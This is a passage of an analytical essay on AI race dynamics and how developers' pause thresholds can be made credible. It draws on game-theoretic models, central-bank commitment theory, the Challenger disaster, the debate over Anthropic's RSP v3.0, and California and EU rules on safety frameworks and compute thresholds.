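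*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants took account of their opponent's previous choice, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This suggests that a developer's response to a rival also depends on who is ahead. A leader that pauses is trying to influence followers, who may pause too or use the time to catch up. However, companies with boards and investors may behave differently from people playing a game.

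Governments may take a costly pause more seriously than a warning. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors point out that companies can support regulation out of self-interest, because common rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A government might therefore discount a company's call for rules, but giving up revenue is stronger evidence that the company believes the danger is real.

After Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). Nobody knows whether an actual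 pause would have achieved more than Amodei's call did.

### Why rivalry erodes safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early model of how competition reduces caution. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

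A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety slightly gains a better chance of winning but takes more risk if it wins. These effects balance when

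s = μ ÷ (e × n),

or at full safety if that is more than 1. More teams and greater enmity both reduce safety. A higher μ increases it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

With μ set at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
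| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowledge of capabilities increases the danger here because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has less room to be careful. When all capabilities are known, the leader's safety equals its advantage over the next team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Adding teams generally makes disaster more likely, but it makes disaster less likely if skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team that takes large risks is then less likely to win.

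The teams in the model choose once and can't respond to each other. This makes the model a poor guide to whether companies should reveal when they pause, because revealing a pause matters only if others can react.

### Racing and pacing between companies

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts effort from safety to speed. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. As Dziuda explains, a company that stays out of the race would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. As in the marginal-risk argument, each company responds sensibly to a danger that all of them create.

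Gan estimates the effect of rivalry in a scenario with three labs. A lab that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier and a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but it counts only a third of the extra hazard. It will therefore accept another month of delay only if that lowers the total hazard by at least 0.083. A reduction of 0.0025 would be enough under a common rule chosen for the labs' joint benefit.

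When labs race, they follow the full-speed path in Gan's earlier scenario, which has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The common rule lengthens development from 18 months to 69 and lowers that chance to 6 percent. The difference between these outcomes depends partly on how strong Gan made the competition, which was set so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research.

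Requiring more safety work without limiting speed achieves less. If every lab raises safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the risk falls only to 54 percent, because the labs race faster in response. One lab's restraint also achieves much less than a common rule. When the labs are nearly level and one slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the prize is large enough relative to their other stakes. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

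#### When companies can respond to each other

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can at any time change how fast their capabilities grow. A safety threshold rises at a constant rate, like a scheduled pause threshold, and disaster becomes possible whenever the leading company's capability exceeds it. The companies care only about their profits, which a disaster would end for both.

In one version, the hazard is constant above the threshold. Suppose that, at full speed, a company's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2 and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate of 1, while safety advances at half of full speed.

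- If the hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing course alone. Permanent pacing along the threshold is not.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless of the danger is not.

If safety advances at nine tenths of full speed, the two dividing lines fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes companies more willing to respect a threshold and also allows the threshold to rise sooner.

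In the middle range, two companies can sustain pacing through reciprocity, where each keeps to the threshold while the other does and races forever once either exceeds it. A company that can hide its internal models gains a head start before its rival notices, so this arrangement fails if detection takes long enough. Outside evaluators who monitor internal models could shorten the delay.

Visibility matters even more if stopping is permanent. In that case, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that companies that immediately see each other stop have a common upper limit on how far they will go. In one example, two companies stop by the time the hazard reaches 0.3 if they split the market equally whatever they do. If progress also wins market share, the limit rises to 0.8 at the paper's middle setting for the strength of that rivalry, so the companies stop later even with perfect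 information.

Two rival companies may race until disaster is certain if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, or if each thinks it too likely that the other will never stop. When trust is moderate, detecting a stop faster can do harm, because each company may wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

### When a mutual moratorium is stable

Roussel and colleagues ask when two states would both choose to halt work on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant tasks. Each state either pauses, which makes its AI safe, or races, which raises its chance of winning but carries a 15 percent chance of losing control if it wins. The value of a safe win is 1, and C is the harm from losing control on the same scale.

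A mutual pause is stable if neither state would gain by racing while the other pauses. At a higher C, both states would pause even if the other raced. Their formulas give these cut-offs:

| Situation | Mutual pause is stable if C is at least | Both pause whatever the other does if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, loser gets nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, loser gets 30% of the benefit | 0.8 | 5.9 |
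| Equal states, loser gets nothing, outcome less predictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| One state has a 73% chance of winning if both act alike | 2.8 | 13.4 |

Equal states with everything to lose will keep a mutual pause if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. But a race is also stable until that ratio reaches 8.9. Between those values, each state prefers a mutual pause but will race if it expects the other to.

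In the last row, the state that is behind has the stricter requirement because it has less chance of winning without cutting corners. If the leading state wants a moratorium, it may need to offer the other state a share of the benefits.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because experts, the public and governments have grown more worried since 2023. A RAND model of the same competition suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. The disagreement is largely about how leaders weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of losing. The formulas are consistent with either outcome, and concern in opinion polls is weak evidence of what a government would do when it was close to winning.

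### How long a mutual pause can last

Even if both states want a pause, growing stocks of computing power make it harder to sustain. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that secretly resumes research later in the pause has more computing power, so it reaches the leader's frozen level sooner:

| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Agreement sustainable in the example? |
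|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | No |

The last column depends on a game with invented payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 1 from an open race and 3.2 from an undetected breakout. A breakout that the other country detects in time leads to an open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile if the chance of detection is at least 32 percent, since

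0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5.

As the time to catch up shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance of detection. After month 18.9, the monitoring this requires costs more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to at least month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If both countries also commit to the leader's level of safety research, cooperation becomes safer and the agreement can last until month 25.5.

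Near-equal rivals have less time. At the original monitoring cost, no agreement could start if the follower had as much computing power as the leader. A 32 percent detection rate only removes the incentive to cheat, and a country that tried anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

Gan treats a temporary overtaking as decisive, but in this scenario a leader that restarted on schedule would still reach the final milestone first. If racing is as dangerous as in the main scenario, the threat to restart is also not believable at first, because the follower knows the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and with the original monitoring cost the agreement is then sustainable only until month 10.4.

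### Loosening when rivals are reckless

A developer could relax its threshold when a rival passes the same level without adequate safeguards. The case for this is strongest when the developer is much safer than the rival, the rival is close behind, and a pause would substantially raise the rival's chance of finishing first. The developer therefore needs to know the rival's internal capabilities and safeguards and how quickly the rival could progress alone, but a public release reveals only part of this.

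Requiring a developer to remain safer than its rival doesn't prevent a large increase in total risk. Suppose four developers each create a 5 percent risk and a fifth creates 10 percent, for a total of 27 percent. If each of the four lets its risk rise to 9 percent, each adds only about three points to the total and remains safer than the fifth, but the total rises to 38 percent.

The argument also sets no upper limit on risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. A developer that adopts this policy needs a separate limit on its own risk that stays fixed whatever its rivals do.

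### Tightening when the lead is long

A developer with a long lead can pause with less risk of losing it. It could therefore adopt a stricter threshold while it is well ahead and return to its ordinary one as the lead shrinks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger known advantage makes the leading team more careful.

This policy needs an estimate of the lead in months, and the difference between public test scores is a poor substitute. A rival may have a stronger model that it hasn't released, or it may depend so heavily on copying the leader that it would slow down when the leader did. During a long pause, the lead in months can also shrink while the capability gap stays the same.

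Slowing down may also not be worth it commercially for a leader. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced, because the rival never slows down. If the rival would slow down too, slowing down is the better choice for the leader.

A threshold that tightens only when a developer is ahead protects the public least in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. If two developers each believe they are behind, neither will tighten its threshold. A long lead is therefore a good reason to add precautions, but the ordinary threshold still has to be strict enough to protect the public when a developer has no lead.

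### A line that binds only if others accept it

A developer could instead promise to stop at a stated level if its rivals promise the same. Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* that in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and Amodei said he would prefer that. A conditional promise can turn such statements into an offer that others can accept, without requiring anyone to stop alone.

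An agreement to pause at a shared threshold works best when every developer prefers a mutual pause but fears being the only one to stop. It does little if a rival would race even against a paused opponent. The developers need to agree on how to measure the threshold, and each needs to learn of a violation early enough to respond. They need to know whether their rivals are keeping to the terms, but not how careful those rivals are in general.

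Developers also have to decide how many rivals must accept a shared promise before it takes effect. If every developer must join, one refusal leaves all of them free to continue. Suppose five developers each carry a 10 percent risk. An agreement among three of them to cut their own risk to 2 percent would lower the total from 41 to 24 percent. If all five had to sign, a single refusal would prevent that reduction. Until enough rivals accept, each developer still needs a threshold that applies to it alone.

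## Whether a threshold that can be changed still binds

A developer that promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do can usually still amend the policy that contains the promise. The promise does little to bind the developer unless something deters it from amending the policy when the promise becomes hard to keep. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in central banks, which can also break their promises.

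### Time inconsistency

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government can make the best possible plan and later want to abandon it, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Economists call this time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses there, protecting them is the better choice, and people build because they can foresee this.

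A promise to pause can fail in the same way. Suppose a developer promises to stop if a model reaches a stated capability before safeguards are ready, and it sees a 20 percent chance of that happening. The promise immediately gains it 3 units of value through the trust of recruits, customers and regulators. If it paused, it would lose 10 units in business and avoid harm it values at 4 units, for a net loss of 6.

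- When the developer makes the promise, its expected value is 3 − 0.2 × 6 = 1.8. The promise is worth making even if the developer is certain to keep it.
- When a model reaches the line, the developer has already collected the 3, and stopping would now cost it 6. It would rather continue.

The developer has learned nothing about the pause that it didn't know at the start. If others foresee the outcome, they won't trust the promise, and the developer will lose the 1.8 as well. It would therefore benefit from a way to bind itself, such as a penalty of more than 6 for breaking the promise.

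A developer can also break a promise for a better reason, such as learning that the threshold measures the wrong thing. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which reason is the real one, since a developer that only wants to avoid pausing can usually find some new information to cite.

Promises can also be partly reliable. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) models a central bank that makes the best plan it can and then breaks it with a constant probability. If that probability were 20 percent a year, a promise would have about an even chance of lasting three years. A constant probability fits a pause threshold poorly, though, because there is little temptation to break the promise until a model nears the threshold.

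### Escape clauses that are costly to use

In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann studied a government that gives control of monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. The government can override the banker but incurs a penalty if it does. After a small economic shock, overriding isn't worth the penalty, so the banker keeps inflation low. After a very large shock it would be, so the banker changes policy enough to avoid being overridden. Lohmann showed that the best penalty is neither zero nor prohibitive, and that with the right penalty this arrangement works better than either a banker nobody can override or a government that sets monetary policy itself.

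The same reasoning applies to a developer's promise to pause. Suppose that when a model reaches the threshold, pausing is right for society 90 percent of the time and a serious mistake the other 10 percent, perhaps because a reckless rival would take over.

| | Ordinary case (90%) | Exceptional case (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Value to society of pausing | +4 | −20 |
| Developer's gain from continuing | 3 | 12 |

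With full discretion, the developer always continues, and its promise is worth nothing to society. Under a rigid rule, it always pauses, which is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 1.6 on average. If the developer can continue by paying a cost of 5, it pauses in ordinary cases and continues in exceptional ones. This is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 5 = 3.1 on average, even if the cost is a pure loss to society. Any cost between 3 and 12 would lead to the same behavior.

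An escape clause that relies only on a penalty for using it works only if the developer gains more from continuing when that is justified than when it isn't. If the developer gained 12 in both cases, a penalty below 12 would never stop it and a higher one would always stop it. This may well be true of AI, because the most dangerous models could also be the most profitable. The clause would then need a condition that someone other than the developer can check, as well as a penalty.

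The escape clause is also less useful when exceptions are rare. If 1 percent of cases are exceptional, the rigid rule is worth 3.76 and the escape clause 3.91, a gain of just 0.15. But with the clause, society loses almost everything if the cost turns out to be too low to deter the developer. With these numbers, the rigid rule is better if the chance of that is more than about 4 percent. If 10 percent of cases are exceptional, the chance would have to be nearly 50 percent for the rigid rule to be better.

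Rigid rules are not always worth having. Orphanides (1999) found that when discretion gives a central bank useful flexibility, a rule is best only in certain circumstances.

### Who makes a broken promise costly

A government can abolish an institution as easily as it created it, so something else has to deter it from doing so. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, argues that the deterrent is an audience that notices the change and punishes it. She compares a man who asks a woman in a restaurant how she would feel about marrying him with a couple who exchange vows in a church. The man can later dispute what he promised, but the couple would find that much harder because their relatives heard the vows.

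Audiences differ in what they notice and how much power they have to punish. Voters can remove a government, but they follow only simple signals, such as a devaluation or the dismissal of a central banker. Specialists can recognise and excuse a justified exception, but they usually have less power to punish an unjustified one. Anthropic had both a general and a specialist audience when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor told general readers that the company had dropped its pledge, while specialists argued about a footnote that had allowed exceptions for years.

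A simple promise to stop at a stated level is therefore easier for the public to enforce, while enforcing a detailed conditional one takes experts who follow it closely. Either kind of enforcement can fail if the audience never believed the promise. People who expected the developer to break its word have no trust to withdraw, so the developer loses less by breaking it.

### The Challenger launch decision

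An audience can punish only the changes it notices. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how a limit at NASA loosened through small exceptions. Rubber rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets, and under the original design, hot gas was not supposed to erode them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one, but they calculated that a ring could survive more damage and accepted the risk. When later flights brought worse erosion, they judged it against what earlier flights had survived rather than against the original design. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

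Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, gave an example of how officials reasoned. On one flight, an O-ring eroded a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design allowed no erosion, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

In July 1985, after a seal had failed completely in one joint, NASA managers placed a formal constraint on launches, which meant that someone had to resolve the problem or waive the constraint before each flight. They waived it for six flights in a row. The commission found that the senior officials who approved launches knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers.

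On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against launching Challenger in weather colder than at any previous shuttle launch. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch the next day, killing all seven people on board.

Vaughan argues that the people involved mostly followed NASA's rules, including those on waivers, and did not knowingly gamble with lives. Later critics dispute this account. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected in 1999 that she gave too much weight to culture and too little to power. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who refused to sign the launch recommendation, described heavy pressure from NASA. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned in a memo six months before the launch that the seals could cause a catastrophe, so the risk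 had not come to seem normal to everyone.

The two accounts suggest different precautions for AI companies. If Vaughan is right, honest staff can loosen a threshold without realising it, so they should compare each proposed change with the original limit as well as with the latest version. If her critics are right, some staff will see the danger clearly, and someone who shares their concern needs the power to stop the decision. Challenger is also a single case, famous because it ended in disaster. Engineers often relax limits that were too cautious, but few people write about those decisions.

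### The dispute over Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic made a large, public change to its Responsible Scaling Policy rather than a quiet exception. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, gives the fullest defence of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

#### The case for the change

Karnofsky argues that a rigid commitment helps only if its writers foresaw the future well enough, and that otherwise it makes the right decision harder later. People generally understood Anthropic's old policy to require protecting its model weights from state-backed attackers once its models crossed the next thresholds. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that the models would cross them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection ready in time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down almost as much. He thought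 either would be a mistake for one company acting alone.

He also thinks the policy distorted the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the capability. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. The argument is strong because a pause threshold protects nobody if the company that must pause also decides, under pressure, how to interpret the tests.

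Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and used its escape clause when necessary. In 2023 METR suggested a demanding version of such a clause, which would require a developer invoking it to admit that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky now doubts that such an admission would alarm many people while the evidence of danger is ambiguous. He expects that rivals would mainly learn that they could drop their own commitments whenever keeping them became inconvenient. In Lohmann's terms, the penalty for using the clause would have been too small.

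Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the clause would also have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk, whether or not this was true. The two researchers, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked version 3.0 at first but came to think that openly dropping the commitment was better than keeping one the company wouldn't follow. They add that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards by default and could lower them if rivals did less, but now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

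#### The case against it

The critics mainly complain that other people had relied on the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) collects much of the evidence. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. In an earlier online discussion, a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and suggested that the critic hadn't read the policy.

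Hubinger says he meant only that the policy clearly defined the thresholds, not that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka answers that the critic had asked when Anthropic would actually pause, and that no one can tell this from a policy the company can rewrite at will.

Mowshowitz argues that broken promises make future ones less believable, including any that AI companies and governments might make to each other. He thinks that if Anthropic's commitment depended on what rivals did, the company should have said so prominently from the start. The second version of the policy included a clause about rivals, but he reads it as an emergency provision, not a statement that Anthropic would hold back only if others did.

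Mowshowitz and Habryka accept more of the case for the change than the tone of the argument suggests. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz says essentially nobody wants the company to make a senseless pause just because it promised to, and he credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the old policy. But they still want Anthropic to face consequences for having made the promise.

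#### How much a change should cost

Karnofsky would like people to judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening. He accepts that revisions should face some friction, but less than version 3.0 did.

The theory of time inconsistency supports the critics on this point. A voluntary promise is believable largely because of a presumption against loosening it. Without that presumption, the developer in the earlier example would gain trust, reach the threshold and then give reasons for continuing that outsiders couldn't easily check.

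Karnofsky also questions how much people relied on the policy. He suspects there is some truth in the claims but has seen few specifics about who promised what and who acted on it. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, concedes that many employees' early statements showed poor judgement by making the policy sound more ironclad than it was. He also says that the policy played some role in recruiting people worried about safety, and that no version made clear exactly what a "commitment" was.

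#### Whether Anthropic learned something new

Some of Anthropic's reasons were new, such as tests being less clear than it had expected about whether a model was dangerous. But Anthropic says it recognised when it wrote the policy that a company acting alone would probably find some of the later safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve. Karnofsky had thought that security against state attackers would be impossible if powerful AI came soon, but he supported the goal and expected to "figure something out" later.

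That part of the story looks like time inconsistency. People foresaw that the promise might become too hard to keep, made it while that difficulty was still distant, and left the problem for later. But Anthropic expected governments to help by then, so it wasn't simply trying to gain trust with a promise it planned to break.

The timing also counts in Karnofsky's favour, because it shows that the rewrite was not a last-minute response to Claude Opus 4.6. He began pushing for it in February 2025, a year before Anthropic found it hard to rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. Thomas says staff were discussing something similar in January 2025. The leaders did, however, expect to soon reach thresholds that would be costly to comply with.

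#### Removing the pressure

A forum commenter called aysja drew the opposite lesson from the pressure Karnofsky describes, arguing that if the prospect of a pause pushes a company to understate risk, that is a reason to doubt it can govern itself. Removing the pause makes it easier for the company to be honest about risk but also leaves it free to release a dangerous model. Karnofsky replied that people everywhere feel pressure not to admit mistakes, and that this doesn't show a failure of governance.

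Both sides agree that the pressure existed, but that is at least as good a reason to have someone else read the test results as it is to drop the pause. Medical researchers faced a similar problem, and they kept their stopping rules but gave interim results to independent monitoring boards.

Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without a clear trigger, danger could increase gradually and never produce a moment that alarms anyone. His concern recalls the Challenger case. Version 3.0's regular Risk Reports could help if readers compare each one with the first, but much less if they compare it only with the previous one.

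Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to use its rivals' behaviour as an excuse to continue in nearly every case. He promised to admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for a long time at significant cost. Anthropic's postponement of a pretraining run in November shows that a company can hold back after dropping a promise to do so, but the delay was short, so it only weakly tests his prediction.

### Ways to limit self-serving changes

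A developer that wants to correct mistakes without inviting suspicion can restrict how it changes a threshold. This section compares five such restrictions.

**Easy tightening and hard loosening.** Staff could tighten a threshold at once, but loosening it would need a much higher level of approval. This protects against the more dangerous error, but it may discourage developers from setting strict thresholds in the first place. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) gives the cost of reneging as a key reason governments avoid strong commitments. Karnofsky similarly says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if he had expected people to see loosening it as dishonourable. A trial period in which the developer can easily withdraw a new restriction could help. Someone also has to decide what counts as loosening, which is difficult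 when a developer rewords a threshold or replaces one test with another.

A looser threshold could take effect only after a notice period of, say, 90 days. Critics would have time to respond, and the developer couldn't use the change for a decision it faces today. But a developer often knows months ahead that a model will approach the threshold, so it can announce the change early. The notice period therefore has to be longer than the developer can reliably forecast, which also delays correcting a threshold that really was too strict.

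Publishing the reasons for changing a threshold takes little effort and helps specialists tell a justified exception from a convenient one. The reasons are most useful if the developer also states what evidence would have led it to keep the old threshold. Otherwise it can list only the considerations that favor the change and leave readers to guess how much each one mattered.

An independent body could veto a looser threshold. This addresses the company's conflict of interest most directly, provided that the company can't choose or replace the body's members at will. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has a weaker safeguard, which relies on bodies within the company's own governance. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk. Suitable outsiders are hard to find because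 many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them, as Karnofsky says about external reviewers.

A policy could require that, once tests suggest a model is near a threshold, the developer judge that model by the existing rule and apply any looser rule only to later models. The developer may then have to delay a model because of a threshold it no longer believes in, but it can't write a rule to fit a result it has already seen. The policy needs to define when this requirement takes effect, such as when a model first reaches an early-warning level.

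Two of Anthropic's changes show how much these restrictions differ in practice.

| Restriction | Security standard amended, 14 May 2025 | Unilateral pause dropped, 24 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tightening, hard loosening | Harder to pass, if someone classed it as loosening | Harder to pass |
| 90 days' notice | Too late for Claude Opus 4, released eight days later | In force from 25 May 2026 |
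| Published reasons | Little effect, since Anthropic called the change minor | No effect, since Anthropic published detailed reasons |
| Outside approval | An independent body would have had to agree | An independent body would have had to agree |
| No loosening during a live decision | Blocked for Claude Opus 4 | No effect, since Anthropic had already decided about Claude Opus 4.6 |

A ban on changes during a live decision would have stopped the small amendment but not the large one. Only outside approval could have blocked both permanently, though a reasonable outside body might well have approved version 3.0. A developer therefore gains most from combining the ban, which takes little effort and is easy to check, with outside approval for any change that removes a required pause.

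### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe what would trigger an update. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

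SB 53 gives a developer 30 days after a material change to its framework to justify the change, so the developer can use a looser threshold before explaining it. If the law had applied to Anthropic's amendment of 14 May 2025 and the amendment had counted as material, the company could have waited until 13 June to justify it, three weeks after releasing Claude Opus 4. The law also prohibits developers from ignoring a published framework but not from weakening one, so a developer that expects to miss its own standard has a reason to amend it first.

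The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, sets out a voluntary way for developers to meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to:

- record how and why it changed its framework, with a version number and date
- give the EU's AI Office the unredacted update within five business days of confirming it
- assess the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate
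- continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under the criteria in its framework

Under the European rules, each change quickly reaches a regulator, and the AI Act's duty to reduce serious risks still applies however the developer rewrites its criteria. The AI Office therefore has grounds to challenge a change that leaves those risks too high. But neither the Code nor SB 53 requires advance notice or outside approval, or bars changes while a decision is being made, and both let the developer write the first version of its own limits.

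Developers can also keep their legal duties separate from their more ambitious promises, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. If the duty to explain changes covers only the documents they wrote to comply with the law, either company could loosen the pause threshold in its voluntary policy without having to justify the change to a regulator.

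## Rules for changing a threshold that are set in advance

A rule set in advance determines a threshold's new value, or at least specifies the evidence that value will depend on. Notice periods and outside approval restrict only when a threshold can change and who can change it. Lawmakers, companies and researchers have proposed several such rules. Some use quantities that are easy to measure, such as computing power, and others use the probability of catastrophe.

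### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any used for later fine-tuning. Developers of models above these thresholds take on extra duties, such as assessing and reporting risks, but they don't have to pause.

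The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 2027. It can only recommend a new threshold, which the legislature would have to pass. Neither law includes a formula for calculating a new threshold.

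A formula would be useful because a fixed compute threshold allows more capable models every year. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given capability each year. After three years, a training run just under a threshold of 10²⁵ operations produces a model that would have needed almost 8 × 10²⁵ at the start. To cover the same capability, the threshold would have to fall to about 1.25 × 10²⁴.

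But chips also get cheaper, so more small companies can afford to cross any given threshold. A regulator that wants to cover only the leading developers would need to raise it. The direction of change depends on whether the threshold is meant to catch dangerous models or the most advanced ones, and legislators have to decide that before they can write a rule that adjusts it automatically.

If the purpose is to catch dangerous models, the regulator could publish a schedule that halves the training-compute threshold every year, or divide the threshold by the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency. The second method follows the evidence more closely, but leading companies keep their best algorithms secret, so a regulator that saw only public ones would lower the threshold too slowly. Neither method accounts for the computing power a model uses while it works on a task, which can also make it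 more dangerous.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, used OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to propose that developers agree on shared limits. Their two principles are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold (quoted in Downes, 2026).

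The limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grows and as people become more capable. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that Altman and Brockman want limits even for well-behaved systems, because they think even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if people understood far too little of it.

#### How perplexity works

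OpenAI suggests measuring progress mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text that it didn't see in training. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens.

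A lower score means better prediction. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of a model's intelligence comes from this kind of training, and that other methods largely harness it. He also published OpenAI's own scores, some of which appear in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The conversion in the last column below assumes natural logarithms.

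| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms as well as extra computing power, so a limit based on it would not go out of date the way a compute limit does. But it measures only the first stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and from models that reason before they answer. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed almost all of that progress.

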